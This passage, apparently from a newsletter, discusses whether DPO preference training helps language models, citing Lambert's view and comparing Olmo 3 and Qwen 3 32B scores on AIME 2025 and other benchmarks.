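Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one. He expects it to work well in recipes like Olmo's, where the SFT data come from many teachers, and to help less in cleaner recipes. He also observes that DPO seldom comes up in discussions of the most capable models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full training recipes for their leading models, including the preference data, the loss functions, and the order and size of the stages, so we can't tell from public information whether those models use DPO. Open-weight developers reveal more, but often not enough to separate the effects of each stage. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen 3 32B without its base model.

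Olmo 3 provides some evidence against a strict reading of Lambert's view, because the best 7-billion-parameter model in the ten-test comparison was trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 Think also beat Qwen 3 32B on AIME 2025, 78.1 to 70.9, although Qwen scored higher on ZebraLogic and LiveCodeBench.

But DPO's advantage might shrink with more reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, the model trained without DPO nearly caught up within 1,000 steps, and on OMEGA, another mathematics test, the two models finished with similar scores. The institute ran the full 2,300 steps only on a model already trained with DPO, so nobody knows whether a 32-billion-parameter model without DPO would have reached the same scores.
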